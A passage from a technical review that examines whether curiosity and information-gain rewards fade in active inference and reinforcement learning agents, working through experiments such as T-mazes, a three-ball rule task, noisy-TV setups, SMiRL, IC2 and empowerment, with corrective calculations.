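*Sophisticated Inference*, the paper with the gambling game, describes a planner that scores an action by working out what it would believe after each likely observation and scoring the next actions under those beliefs. It then adds the average of these later scores to the action's immediate score. Repeating this for every future move would take too long, so the planner drops any branch with a probability below 1/16. In a maze with about ten billion possible four-move paths, it typically evaluates several hundred. Nuijten and colleagues class this planner with later methods, such as Branching Time Active Inference, that find plans by specialised procedures instead of by inference alone.

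Friston and colleagues tested the planner in a T-maze with a cue that was right 95 per cent of the time. After the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left, which the simulated rat could learn. A rat that planned two moves ahead stopped consulting the cue at trial 16, while one that planned only one move ahead stopped at trial 10. The two-move planner stayed curious for longer because it valued the cue both for its information and for the reward that the information would help it get.

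The order reversed when visiting the cue carried a penalty of 1. The cue provides 0.495 nats of information, which is less than the penalty, so the one-move planner never left the centre and learned nothing. The two-move planner also counted the 1.8 nats expected from the following move, so it visited the cue until trial 12. These trial numbers come from single runs in which the agent always took the best-scoring action, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show typical durations.

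A larger maze tested curiosity about parameters. Each of its 64 squares either gave a mild shock or was safe, and the rat did not know which squares gave shocks. Without a destination, it visited nearly every square in 64 moves, because squares lost most of their novelty once visited. With the information term removed, it returned to its starting square and stayed there.

How strongly this rat wants to explore depends on an approximation. Friston and colleagues calculate novelty with a formula that reduces to (K − 1)/(2a), the large-tally approximation derived earlier for K outcomes and a total tally of a. Here each outcome starts with a tally of only 1/64:

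| | Formula in the simulation | Exact information gain |
|---|---|---|
| New square | 16 nats | 0.67 nats |
| Square visited once | 0.48 nats | 0.05 nats |

The formula exceeds the limit of 0.693 nats for two possible outcomes and makes a new square about 24 times as attractive as it should be. This overestimate affects behaviour. Safety has a log preference of 1 and a shock −1, so leaving a safe square for an unknown one gives up about 1 nat. The exact information gain is smaller than that loss, so an agent using it with a curiosity coefficient of 1 would stay put. The overestimate may also have affected behaviour in the experiment by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, where the rat went to the risky arm even though the exact gain from the first visit was 0.43 nats, less than the 1 nat of preference it gave up at even odds.

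When Friston and colleagues gave the rat a preference for the centre of the maze, it learned the shortest route within four visits of eight moves each. It explored mainly the squares around that route. It could still have learned a lot about the other squares, but its preferences outweighed its curiosity about them.

### Eighty-one candidate rules

These rats only had to learn a few probabilities or find out which context they were in. In the three-ball task from the opening section, which Friston and colleagues published as a preprint in December 2025, the agent must also discover a rule. Each trial has three balls, on the left, in the centre and on the right, and each is randomly coloured red, green or blue. The agent can look at one ball at a time and can choose a colour. It hears whether its choice was correct, or nothing if it makes no choice. A trial allows five moves, and a move can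 combine a look with a choice.

The colour of the centre ball determines which ball has the correct colour:

- If the centre ball is red, the correct colour is that of the left ball.
- If it is green, the correct colour is green.
- If it is blue, the correct colour is that of the right ball.

The agent already knows that one ball's colour indicates which ball to match. Any of the three balls could be the indicator, and each of its three colours could point to any of the three positions, so there are 3 × 3³, or 81, candidate rules. Without these constraints, there would be 2⁴³² ways of labelling the combinations of colours, looks and choices as correct or incorrect.

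The agent begins with an average of all 81 rules and adds the feedback to its Dirichlet counts. Bayesian model reduction then estimates how well each rule explains the counts. The agent commits to a rule when the log odds of that rule against all the others combined exceed 16 nats, which corresponds to odds of about nine million to one.

The list of candidates contains duplicates. A footnote in the paper gives 79 distinct rules, but counting them gives 75. "Always match the left ball" is the same rule whichever ball is the indicator, so it appears three times, and so do the equivalent rules for the centre and the right. If one of these were the true rule and the program kept all three copies, each copy could reach a probability of at most one third, so the agent would never reach the threshold, even with nothing left to learn. The true rule in the experiments has no duplicate, so this problem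 did not arise.

### What the information terms contributed

Friston and his co-authors ran 64 games with the full score, then repeated them with the same sequences of colours and some information terms removed. The performance score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones:

| Information terms | Trials to discover the rule | Average performance score |
|---|---|---|
| States, parameters and models | 19.4 on average | 150 |
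| States only | 28.5 on average | 89.2 |
| None | No discovery within 64 trials in about half the games | 51 |

The model and parameter terms together saved about nine trials on average and helped in all but five games. Discovery times ranged from nine trials in a couple of games to more than 40 in others, with a peak at about 14.

One game suggests when each term matters. The agent with all three terms committed at trial 18. The agent without the model term had eliminated most of the rules by trial 32 but could not decide between the last two. Parameter information gain favours rarely seen combinations, even where the remaining rules agree about them. This evidence comes from a single game. The 64-game comparison removed both terms together, so it does not measure their separate contributions.

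The agent with no information terms is a weak baseline. Before committing to a rule, an agent preferred no kind of feedback over another, so without the information terms it acted at random. The experiment shows that directed learning beats random learning in this task, but it does not compare a curious agent with one that seeks information in order to answer correctly.

### A confident mistake

In one of the 64 games, the agent committed to the wrong rule after only six trials. If its odds had been accurate, a mistake at this threshold would occur about once in nine million games, which suggests that the agent sometimes greatly overestimated the strength of its evidence. Friston and his co-authors describe the game as a case of jumping to conclusions, but do not trace the cause. Feedback may sometimes have arrived before the agent had seen all the balls. When that happens, the agent adds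 the feedback to its counts according to its guesses about the unseen colours, some of which are wrong.

When the agent commits to a rule, it replaces its beliefs about the feedback with that rule's, whether or not the rule is correct. A designer can raise the counts at the same time to suppress further novelty seeking. The paper recorded the discovery time of the failed game as 64 trials. If the average of 19.4 trials includes that game, the other 63 games averaged about 18.7.

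Friston and his co-authors compare commitment to an "aha moment" because the agent's confidence and behaviour change abruptly. *Unveiling the Aha! moment* (Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck, 2026) uses Bayesian model reduction similarly in a card-sorting task and also finds sudden changes in behaviour and confidence. In the three-ball task, part of the abruptness comes from the threshold, since crossing it changes the agent's beliefs, preferences and planning horizon all at once.

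### One rule, but new colours every trial

The three-ball agent can run out of things to learn about the rule, but not about the colours, which are new in every trial. The rule stays the same for the whole game, so by the entropy limit the agent can expect to gain at most ln 81, or about 4.39 nats, of information about it. Seeing all three balls in a trial provides 3 ln 3, or about 3.30 nats, about the colours. Over 64 trials, this adds up to as much as 211 nats, about 48 times the limit for the rule.

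An agent that knew the rule from the start still showed some curiosity. In the trial that the paper describes, the agent looked at the centre ball, which was red, then at the left ball, which was also red, and chose red. It kept giving this correct answer for the remaining moves, but while doing so it also looked at the right ball, which had no bearing on the answer.

The look provided ln 3, or 1.10 nats, of information and carried no penalty, because the agent could look and choose in the same move. A penalty of more than 1.10 nats per look would have stopped the agent from inspecting the irrelevant ball. It would still have had a reason to check the centre ball, which it needs for the correct answer. Without a penalty, every new trial gives the agent the same incentive to inspect the irrelevant ball. The effects are limited to where the agent looks, because the designers gave it nothing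 else to do.

### When the preferences switch on

The agent that had to discover the rule switched cleanly from learning to collecting correct answers. Before committing to a rule, it chose a colour on almost every move and got more wrong than right. Afterwards it avoided incorrect answers completely. Friston and his co-authors kept the agent's preferences uninformative until it committed and then switched them on, so its curiosity did not gradually give way to its preferences. They also extended its planning from one move to two.

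Their values make it possible to work out what might have happened if the preferences had applied from the start. Friston and his co-authors do not report this calculation. The log preferences are 2 for a correct answer, 0 for silence and −6 for an incorrect one. If a guess is right with probability p, its advantage over silence on preferences alone is

2p − 6(1 − p) = 8p − 6

so the agent should guess only if p is above 0.75. Now suppose that the agent has seen all the balls, so that each candidate rule predicts the feedback exactly. The feedback is then fully informative about the rule, and its information gain is the entropy of the answer. The agent guesses if

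8p − 6 − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) > 0

which requires p to be above about 0.67. Curiosity makes the agent more willing to guess, but only slightly, because a wrong answer is so unwelcome.

That small change is not quite enough to get it started. While all 81 rules are equally likely, each ball has a one-in-three chance of being the one to match. The agent's best guess therefore depends on how many balls share a colour:

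| Colours of the balls | Share of trials | Chance that the best guess is right | Preference part | Information about the rule | Total, compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1/9 | 1 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 |
| Two alike | 2/3 | 2/3 | −0.667 | 0.637 | −0.030 |
| All different | 2/9 | 1/3 | −3.333 | 0.637 | −2.697 |

An agent that looks one move ahead and always picks the best-scoring action would guess only when all the balls were the same colour. Every rule gives the same answer in that case, so the feedback would teach it nothing. It would stay silent in all the other trials and never discover the rule, even though up to 4.39 nats of information were still available.

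The margin for two matching balls is so narrow that a curiosity coefficient of 1.05 would reverse the result. The score used in the three-ball paper would also reverse the result, because it adds parameter information gain to model information gain. The parameter term contributes about 0.29 nats for a first guess with two matching balls. Because the rule is itself a pattern in those parameters, the score counts the same feedback twice.

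A planner that looked further ahead would not need the information term in that case. If two balls match and the guess is wrong, the correct colour must be the third ball's. So whether the guess is right or wrong, the agent then knows what to choose on its next move. That knowledge is worth 2 nats, which more than makes up for the expected loss of 0.667 on the guess.

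## Experiments with learned models, robots and noise

The agents in the T-maze and the three-ball game could calculate their information gain because researchers had written out every state and observation. A robot with a camera can't, because exact information gain is an average over all the observations an action might bring, with a separate belief update for each. Even an 8-by-8-pixel image with four binary values per pixel has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, a 78-digit number. Designers of larger agents therefore train neural networks to predict what will happen and estimate information gain from the networks' outputs. Whether curiosity fades in such an agent depends on both the estimate and what the agent still has to learn.

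### Three ways to estimate information gain

One method trains an *ensemble*, several networks that learn the same task from different starting points or different samples of the data. The networks should agree where they have had plenty of data, so disagreement is a sign that they have had too little. The estimated information gain is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If half the networks give heads a probability of one in a coin toss and the other half give it zero, the estimate is 0.693 nats. If they all give heads a probability of one half, the estimate is zero, and the uncertainty about the toss counts as noise.

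The networks in an ensemble can still disagree when there is little left to learn. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the exact information gain from another toss is about 0.00005 nats. If imperfect training leaves half the networks predicting heads with probability 0.55 and half with probability 0.45, the estimate from their disagreement is 0.005 nats, a hundred times too high. More tosses won't lower it unless the training improves. An ensemble can also underestimate the gain. If every network starts out predicting heads with probability one half for a coin that none of them has seen, the estimate is zero, although an agent with a tally of one head and one tail would expect to gain 0.193 nats.

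Estimating only the entropy of the predicted observation, without subtracting the noise, takes less computation. This ranks actions correctly if the noise is the same everywhere, as it is in the setting of Caron and colleagues, because subtracting the same amount from every action's score doesn't change their order. If some places are noisier than others, the estimate favours the noisier ones.

A third method measures the divergence between learned distributions before and after an observation. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2024) describes a 2022 version by Kawahara, Ozeki and Mizuuchi, in which every weight of the network has a Gaussian distribution. The agent's curiosity reward is the change in those distributions when the network learns from a new observation. This estimates parameter information gain, so the reward should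 fade in a fixed world. However, the method takes a lot of computation, and if the network learns from several observations at once, it gives one number for the whole batch.

Tinker and colleagues compare beliefs about the hidden state instead. One network forecasts the hidden state from the past and the chosen action, and another revises the forecast once the image arrives. The divergence between the two is the reward, which they call *hidden state curiosity*. Averaged over the observations that actually occur, a divergence of this kind has two parts:

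Average divergence = information gain + divergence of the average revised belief from the forecast

Suppose cartons are fresh half the time, looking inside reveals their condition exactly, and a badly trained network always forecasts "fresh" with probability 0.8. The average divergence is 0.916 nats, of which 0.693 is information about the carton and 0.223 comes from the bad forecast. Training removes the 0.223, but the 0.693 remains as long as new cartons keep arriving. A curiosity reward that falls during training may therefore level off well above zero.

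Tinker and colleagues interpret their agents as seeking information about the forecasting network's parameters. But each of the network's weights is a single number rather than a distribution, so the divergence measures learning about the parameters only through forecast errors.

### The noisy screen

Many curious reinforcement learners use a simpler reward, the error in predicting the next observation. The reward is meant to send the agent where it has not yet learned, because it predicts badly there. Researchers have long known that it fails when observations are noisy. Schmidhuber pointed out in a 2010 review, which Tinker and colleagues quote, that large errors need not mean that the predictions can improve. Pathak and others illustrated the problem in 2017 with an agent watching leaves move in the wind. The agent can never predict how each leaf will move, so the reward for watching never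 runs out. This is usually called the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows random static.

Suppose a screen has 64 pixels, each of which turns black or white at random in every frame. The average surprise is 64 × 0.693, or 44.4 nats per frame, and learning cannot reduce it. After a thousand frames, an agent that keeps a tally for each pixel and treats the colours as noise gains about 0.03 nats from the next one. So an agent driven by prediction error keeps watching, while one driven by exact information gain loses interest.

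As with the coin tosses in the opening section, the agent loses interest in the pictures only if its model represents them as noise rather than a hidden state. The designer of a small model sets this by hand, but in a learned model it depends on training, and the designer may not know the result.

As a remedy, Pathak and his co-authors proposed training a network to work out which action the agent had taken between two images. Details unrelated to the agent's actions, such as leaves, don't help with this task, so the network's summary of each image omits them. The agent then predicts that summary instead of the image itself. The summary might still include a screen whose random pictures change when the agent presses a button, because the agent's action then affects what it sees. According to Tinker and colleagues, the method also works poorly for interactions the agent rarely experiences.

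### Mazes with flickering walls

Tinker and colleagues tested hidden state curiosity against prediction error in simulated mazes. The agent sees a tiny image showing colour and distance, and chooses how far to turn and how fast to go. An episode ends when the agent leaves the maze or after 30 steps. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for running out of time and the same penalty for hitting a wall.

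The maze in the first experiment has an easy exit with a reward of 1 and a harder one, farther away and behind an obstacle, with a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. In the second experiment, the agent spends 500 episodes in a T-maze, then 2,000 in a double T-maze and 4,000 in a triple T-maze. One exit in each maze gives a reward of 10 and the others give a penalty of 0.5. The rewarded exit changes sides from one maze to the next. In half the runs, walls near the wrong exits change to a new random colour at every step.

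Tinker and colleagues compared six types of agent, with 360 agents of each type in each condition. One type had only the reward from the exits. The others added a bonus for varied actions, curiosity that rewards prediction error, hidden state curiosity, or the action bonus with either kind of curiosity. The researchers give the success rates as bar charts, without stating the values. Agents with no bonus did worst, and those with both the action bonus and curiosity did best.

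Flickering walls harmed only the agents with prediction-error curiosity and did no measurable harm to those with hidden state curiosity. In the first maze, the flickering made prediction-error agents significantly less successful at the 99 per cent confidence level, both with and without the action bonus, and some agents circled in front of the walls. In the second experiment, prediction-error agents without the bonus did worse in all three mazes, and those with it did worse in two.

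(The formula printed for the prediction-error bonus is the accuracy of the prediction, which would reward an agent for avoiding noise. The agents' attraction to the walls suggests that the program used the opposite sign.)

The flickering had no effect because of the network's design. The network uses the hidden state to predict the *next* image, and storing a wall's current colour would not help it predict the colour one step later. The training also penalises changes of belief that do not improve predictions. If each random colour lasted ten steps, storing it would help predict the next nine images, and every new colour would bring a new change of belief. The experiment shows resistance to noise that changes at every step, which is an easy case. Tinker and colleagues say that researchers still need to study how the result depends on the weights given to curiosity and the training penalty.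 They found their own settings by extensive trial and error.

Tinker and colleagues do not report how large the curiosity reward was at different stages of training. In the first maze, agents took the easy exit more and more often until about the hundredth episode, then increasingly chose the better one. Tinker and colleagues write that it was as if the agents had become bored. But the agents with only the action bonus made the same switch, so it is not evidence that curiosity faded.

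The rewards put a rough limit on late curiosity. Tinker and colleagues capped the curiosity reward at 1 per step and discounted each later step by a factor of 0.9, so 20 more steps at the cap add up to about 8.8. The better exit in the first maze gives a reward of 5 on average. An agent that has learned these values and leaves with 20 steps remaining must therefore expect staying to bring less than about 0.6 in curiosity reward per step. This does not show whether the curiosity reward was higher earlier.

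Moving the agents to a new maze gave clearer evidence that exploration can resume. Many agents with only the action bonus kept heading for the side where the reward used to be. Agents with hidden state curiosity soon stopped choosing the old exits, whether or not the walls flickered.

Tinker and colleagues also suggest setting a target for the curiosity reward and letting the agent raise the curiosity coefficient whenever the reward is below it. This would work against fading. In a maze with nothing left to learn, the reward could not reach the target, so the coefficient would keep growing, and any small error left in the estimate would get more and more weight.

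### A robot that learns to follow commands

The same group used hidden state curiosity in a larger task. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) simulated a wheeled robot with an arm, a low-resolution camera and 16 touch sensors. The robot receives commands such as "push left the red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 commands. The researchers trained the robots on 60 of these and tested them on the other 120.

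Each episode begins with two objects in random positions, one of which is the object in the command. If the robot achieves any goal, even one not in the command, a simulated tutor names it. The robot gets a reward only for the goal in the command, and the episode then ends. Otherwise the episode lasts 30 steps.

The researchers compared three levels of curiosity, with ten robots at each level. One group had none. The second was curious about vision, touch and the position of its arm, and the third was also curious about the tutor's feedback. Success on untrained commands improved with each level:

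| Curiosity | Training episodes | Success on untrained commands |
|---|---|---|
| All senses and the tutor's feedback | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| None | 60,000 | 41% |
| None | 120,000 | 80.8% |

Curiosity roughly halved the training the robots needed. Given enough time, robots without it nearly caught up, and Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity speeds up learning but is not strictly necessary. Vocabulary size had a more persistent effect. With only 48 possible commands, a third of them used in training, fully curious robots succeeded on 29 per cent of the commands they had not been trained on.

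The group also trained a standard reinforcement learner, which succeeded on almost none of the commands it had not been trained on. That agent lacked both the forecasting network and curiosity, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of curiosity by itself.

Tinker and colleagues again give no measurements of curiosity over training. They describe the robots as playful halfway through training, doing things that did not achieve the command, and as quick and accurate at the end. A robot that completes its command early gives up the curiosity reward it could have collected in the remaining steps, so by the end the reward for completing commands outweighed the reward for curiosity. This may be because curiosity faded, or only because the robots became good enough at the commands to earn more from them.

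The curiosity reward probably did not fade to zero, for two reasons. The second object in each episode has a random colour and shape, and identifying one of 30 equally likely combinations takes 3.4 nats. That uncertainty returns in every episode, however well the robot has learned its world. The robot also learns only from its 256 most recent episodes, which by the end are about 0.4 per cent of the total. If the network forgets situations that no longer appear in those episodes, its forecasts for them get worse and the curiosity reward for them rises.

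Switching off the curiosity term partway through training would directly test whether it matters late in training. The published experiment instead compares robots trained with the term throughout to robots trained without it.

### A curiosity term with the wrong sign

An estimate can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) reviewed eight earlier attempts to combine active inference with deep networks. They found that the definition of expected free energy varied between papers, and they struggled to reproduce some of the results. They then built their own agent piece by piece.

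In the task, the agent sees a square, an ellipse or a heart, which it can move up, down, left or right. It has to take squares to the bottom left corner and the other shapes to the bottom right. When the shape crosses the bottom edge, the agent gets a reward if the crossing is near the correct corner, a penalty if it is near the wrong one, and nothing if it is in the middle. If the shape has not crossed after 50 moves, the agent loses 1 point. Over 500,000 training steps, a standard reinforcement learner collected about 50,000 points and an agent that moved at random lost about 7,000.

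Champion and colleagues tried five versions of the score, each of which the agent was supposed to minimise. All of them contained minus the reward, and four added an information term. With a rule that mostly took the best-scoring action and made fewer random moves over time, the results were:

| Term added to the score | The term is low when | Solved the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of the forecast from the revised belief | The image matches the forecast | No |
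| Divergence of the revised belief from the forecast | The image matches the forecast | No |
| Entropy of the forecast minus entropy of the revised belief | The image removes little uncertainty | No |
| Entropy of the revised belief minus entropy of the forecast | The image removes a lot of uncertainty | No, training broke down |
| None | | Yes |

They derived the version in the top row from expected free energy. An agent that minimises it seeks images it can already predict. In their runs, the agent moved the shape down almost every time and became good at predicting the result. Moving down earns zero on average because the shape is as likely to start on the left as on the right. An agent that only moved in another direction would run out of time and lose 1.

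The error enters through a shortcut in the derivation. In the exact formula, the hidden states and the observations occur together, so that most good smells come from fresh milk. The shortcut keeps the belief that follows a good smell but draws the states from the forecast, as though the smell and the milk were unrelated. For the undecided person at the fridge, this gives:

| Check | Exact term in the score | Term after the shortcut |
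|---|---|---|
| Sniff the milk | −0.368 | +0.511 |
| Read the smudged stamp | 0 | 0 |

Lower is better, so the exact agent sniffs the milk, while the other reads a stamp that tells it nothing.

Champion and colleagues also trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps and then added a fraction of the information term. Even 1 per cent of it sharply reduced the reward. Few experiments test an information term later in training, but this term penalised learning, so the result does not show whether a correct one would fade.

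As printed, only the fourth version in the table rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty. It is also the version whose training broke down, with a numerical error after about 270,000 steps. Champion and colleagues do not trace the cause. This version also failed to solve the task under two other rules for choosing actions. A version with one more network, closer to the full theory, did worse still. Only one of its fifteen variants finished training without a numerical error, and that variant had no information term and performed no better than chance. The experiments are good evidence that deep active inference is easy to get wrong, but weak evidence against curiosity in general.

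The agent without curiosity solved the task but learned a poor model of how the shapes move, whereas an agent that had moved at random predicted their movement well.

Another calculation in the same paper replaces the networks with exact tables and shows a different failure. The agent forecasts the hidden state under each policy but interprets observations using a separate, fixed prior. As Champion and colleagues moved that prior away from the forecast, the information term fell, even though the observation changed the agent's beliefs more.

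Suppose the person thinks one carton is equally likely to be fresh or sour and another is fresh with probability 0.9. Sniffing the first is worth 0.368 nats and sniffing the second is worth 0.146, so the person should start with the first. Now suppose the person works out the belief after a sniff from a prior of 0.9 for both cartons. The value of sniffing the first drops to 0.121 nats while the second stays at 0.146, so the person starts with the carton they already know more about.

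### An agent that grows its own model

*AXIOM* (2025), from the company VERSES, describes an active inference agent that does not use neural networks. The agent divides each image into objects and models their movement using simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing. It learns from one frame at a time and does not store old episodes. The company tested the agent on ten simple games of its own design and reports that the agent outperformed popular reinforcement learning methods within 10,000 steps. The curious robots in the language study had up to 1.8 million steps.

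The agent keeps probability distributions over its parameters, including tallies, so its designers can add an information term without training an ensemble. The information gain from a familiar pattern would shrink as its tallies grew. But the agent also adds a new pattern or object type when the existing ones cannot explain what it sees. Each new component starts with little data, so the agent has more to learn.

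The design limits this by periodically merging redundant components, using the Bayesian model reduction described earlier, and by setting a maximum number of components for each part of the model. A stable game should therefore stop producing new components. Random images might keep producing them until the agent reaches the maximum, because a wall that keeps changing colour could look like a series of new objects. The ten games would be an easy test of this, since their objects are plain shapes of a single colour.

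The game scores compare the whole agent with other learners, so they don't isolate the effect of the information term. *AXIOM* also acknowledges that the agent has not been tried on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning. Ten thousand steps are enough to show how fast an agent learns, but a test of whether its curiosity lasts would have to continue long after it had mastered the game.

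## Experiments in which seeking information changes the environment

Most of the agents described so far could choose where to look but could do little to change what they saw. An agent that can rearrange its surroundings has more ways to gain information, and some of them have lasting effects on the environment.

### Looking, experimenting and rebuilding

In the earlier example, a gate is open or closed and switches with probability 0.1 each minute. An agent can *look* at the gate to find out its position. It can *experiment*, which means acting to see what happens, such as by pulling an unfamiliar lever to find out if it moves the gate. It can also *rebuild*, which means changing the world to make it easier to observe or predict, such as by cleaning a dirty window or wedging the gate shut.

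State information gain rewards the agent for looking, while parameter information gain rewards it for experimenting. The agent's curiosity about the lever fades with repeated pulls, but its curiosity about the gate's position does not fade. The lever is like a coin of unknown bias in this respect.

*Active Inference with People* (2026) uses expected free energy to choose experiments on human participants. The score for each possible design combines how much the participant's response would reveal about the unknown parameters and how desirable that response would be.

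Rebuilding does not belong to a single term. Suppose the agent has no preferences and knew the gate's position a minute ago. The window is so dirty that a look gives the right answer only 80 per cent of the time. Before it looks again, the agent can make one change:

| Change before the next look | State information gain | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.500 |
| Clean the window | 0.325 | 0 |
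| Wedge the gate | 0 | 0.500 |
| Make the gate switch half the time | 0.193 | 0.500 |

Cleaning the window adds 0.252 nats and also helps at later looks, so an agent that plans further ahead will give up more to do it. Wedging the gate leaves nothing to find out, so a purely curious agent would remove a wedge, and it might tamper with the mechanism to make the gate more erratic. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that an agent rewarded for state information gain may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands, and so gain information but become less certain.

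The agent will use the wedge if it prefers a closed gate strongly enough to outweigh the information it would lose. Suppose the window is clean, the gate is closed, and the agent prefers a closed gate to an open one by 9 to 1. The wedge removes a one-in-ten chance of an open gate, which raises the pragmatic value by 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.220 nats. But the agent would also lose 0.325 nats of information, so it leaves the gate free. It uses the wedge only if it prefers a closed gate by more than about 26 to 1.

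### Agents that minimise surprise

In *SMiRL* (short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to seek familiar states. The agent keeps a model of the states it has visited in the current episode, and its reward for reaching a state is the log probability of that state under the model. The agent also sees the model's parameters, so it can learn to accept surprising states now to reach more familiar ones later.

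The SMiRL reward has a pragmatic value, like expected free energy, but no information gain, and its preferences come from the agent's recent experience instead of a designer. If the agent has found the gate closed nine times in ten, its expected reward is −0.325 with the gate free and −0.105 with the gate wedged shut, so it wedges the gate. In the previous calculation, an agent that minimised expected free energy with the same 0.9 preference for a closed gate left the gate free. The longer the gate stays wedged, the more familiar a closed gate becomes to the SMiRL agent, and the more strongly the agent prefers it.

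Berseth and his co-authors tested the reward in environments where things go wrong unless the agent acts. In Tetris, where the board fills up if the player does nothing, the agent learned to play almost perfectly without any reward from the game. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Two novelty-seeking methods did badly on the same tasks. Their Tetris agents made increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and their humanoids jumped off the cliff.

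In Tetris, SMiRL lowered the estimated entropy of the visited states by 11.9 compared with random play, while one of the novelty-seeking methods raised it by 1.5. Berseth and his co-authors deliberately chose unstable environments, and they expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, where an agent can avoid surprise by doing very little.

A surprise-minimising agent may still look for information when that helps it avoid later surprise. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and the doors to a safe room change places each episode. With an added bonus for exploration, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on for much less later. Without the bonus, it did not explore enough to reach the safe room. Because the agent uses information here as a means of avoiding surprise, it has no reason to keep searching once it is in the room.

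The agent builds different structures depending on what is familiar to it. When Berseth and his co-authors started the model with a picture of a Tetris board, the agent arranged its blocks to match, once as a box and once as a checkerboard. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to the objective of a simulated agent that influences energy use. Energy use became more consistent than with the original objective alone.

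After reaching a predictable state, the agent still has to act to stay there, even if the reward has a maximum and the agent is close to it. In Tetris, new blocks keep falling, and in another task the humanoid has to stay on a pedestal while objects fly at it.

### Watching objects or stopping them

When a SMiRL agent sees only part of its surroundings, it can make its observations predictable by staying where little happens. Rhinehart and his co-authors wanted an agent that would instead seek out moving objects and bring them under control, so they developed Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2).

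They compared several rewards, all calculated from a learned model's beliefs about the hidden state:

- *State information gain* is the divergence of the belief after an observation from the forecast before it, as in Tinker and colleagues' hidden state curiosity.
- *Certainty* is minus the entropy of the current belief. Like the "active sensing" in Wei's comparison, it rewards being sure.
- *Niche creation* is SMiRL applied to beliefs. It rewards a belief that assigns high probability to the states the agent has believed in so far during the episode.
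- *IC2* is minus the divergence of the current belief from the average belief so far. It resembles the risk over states in expected free energy, except that the agent's own history supplies the preferences.

The gate shows how these rewards differ. The table gives the long-run reward per minute with a clean window, and includes SMiRL applied to raw observations:

| Reward | Watch the moving gate | Wedge the gate and look | Never look |
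|---|---|---|---|
| State information gain | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Niche creation | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| IC2 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| SMiRL on observations | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |

Only state information gain favours watching the gate over wedging it. An agent rewarded for certainty is indifferent between the two, because it is sure of the gate's position either way.

Rhinehart and his co-authors used three environments. *TwoRoom* has an empty room and a room with moving particles. The agent can stop a particle permanently by "tagging" it. In the larger version, the agent sees a 5-by-5 area of a 15-by-15 world with five particles. In a Doom arena, the agent stands in the centre and can turn or shoot as monsters approach. In the third environment, a box bounces around a large room, and the agent can freeze it or trap it against a wall. The researchers defined none of the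 rewards in terms of tagging, killing or capturing. They trained each agent for five million steps, then evaluated 50 episodes from each of three training runs.

The agents rewarded for state information gain found the moving objects and watched them, but mostly left them alone. In Doom, they turned until a monster was close and then kept it in the centre of the view. The IC2 agents tagged the particles, froze the box and shot the monsters. The SMiRL agents, which treated their observations as the state, tended to hide from moving objects.

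An agent rewarded for both niche creation and state information gain trapped the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and his co-authors suggest that the remaining movement gave the agent more information.

This is the most direct experimental evidence that a reward for looking does not by itself lead an agent to take control. However, it covers only one kind of change to the environment, since the agents could make objects more predictable but could not clean a window, remove a wall or add a lamp. The gate calculation suggests that a curious agent would do those things if it could.

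The long-run scores do not fully explain the IC2 agents' behaviour. An agent that never looks has a constant belief, which always equals its own average and so earns the best possible IC2 reward. The trained agents still searched for objects and stopped them. This may be because a learned model's beliefs about unseen objects do not stay constant, but the experiments do not test this.

### The drive to know and the drive to control

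*Empowerment* is an agent's capacity to influence its own future observations. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, define it as the mutual information between the agent's past actions and future states, which is how much knowing one would reveal about the other. Written for observations, it looks much like information gain:

Information gain = H[observation] − H[observation, given the hidden state]

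Empowerment = H[observation] − H[observation, given the action]

In the second formula, the agent chooses its actions so as to make the difference as large as possible. Here are both quantities for four gates behind a clean window. For information gain, the agent already knows its own action and where the gate was a minute ago:

| Gate | Information gain from a look | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Switches by itself, with no controls | 0.325 | 0 |
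| Goes where the agent sets it, nine times in ten | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Always goes where the agent sets it | 0 | 0.693 |
| Wedged | 0 | 0 |

An agent seeking information prefers either of the top two gates, while an agent seeking control prefers the third. For the two gates that the agent can set, information and control add up to 0.693 nats, so any gain in control reduces information by the same amount. Neither agent benefits from a wedged gate, and only an agent that wants the gate to stay where it is would prefer one.

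*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) connects empowerment to active inference in two ways. If an agent has no preferences, minimising expected free energy maximises the mutual information between states and observations. Maximising a form of empowerment, the mutual information between policies and later observations, is also equivalent to minimising an energy in variational inference. The paper cites an earlier claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all policies are equally risky.

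These results show that the two drives have the same mathematical form, but not that they are interchangeable. If risk is equal for every policy, policies can differ only in ambiguity, which is zero for all four gates in the table. To get empowerment, a theorist has to replace the hidden state with the agent's policy. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also makes a change to reach its link, reversing the sign of a regularisation term from a free-energy objective so that the agent maximises the term instead of minimising it.

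The empowerment-seeking agent in Rhinehart and colleagues' comparison did not learn to control the objects, although in two of the environments it looked at them somewhat more often than a random agent did. Permanently tagging a particle removes any later influence over it, so an agent that values keeping its options open may have little reason to tag one.

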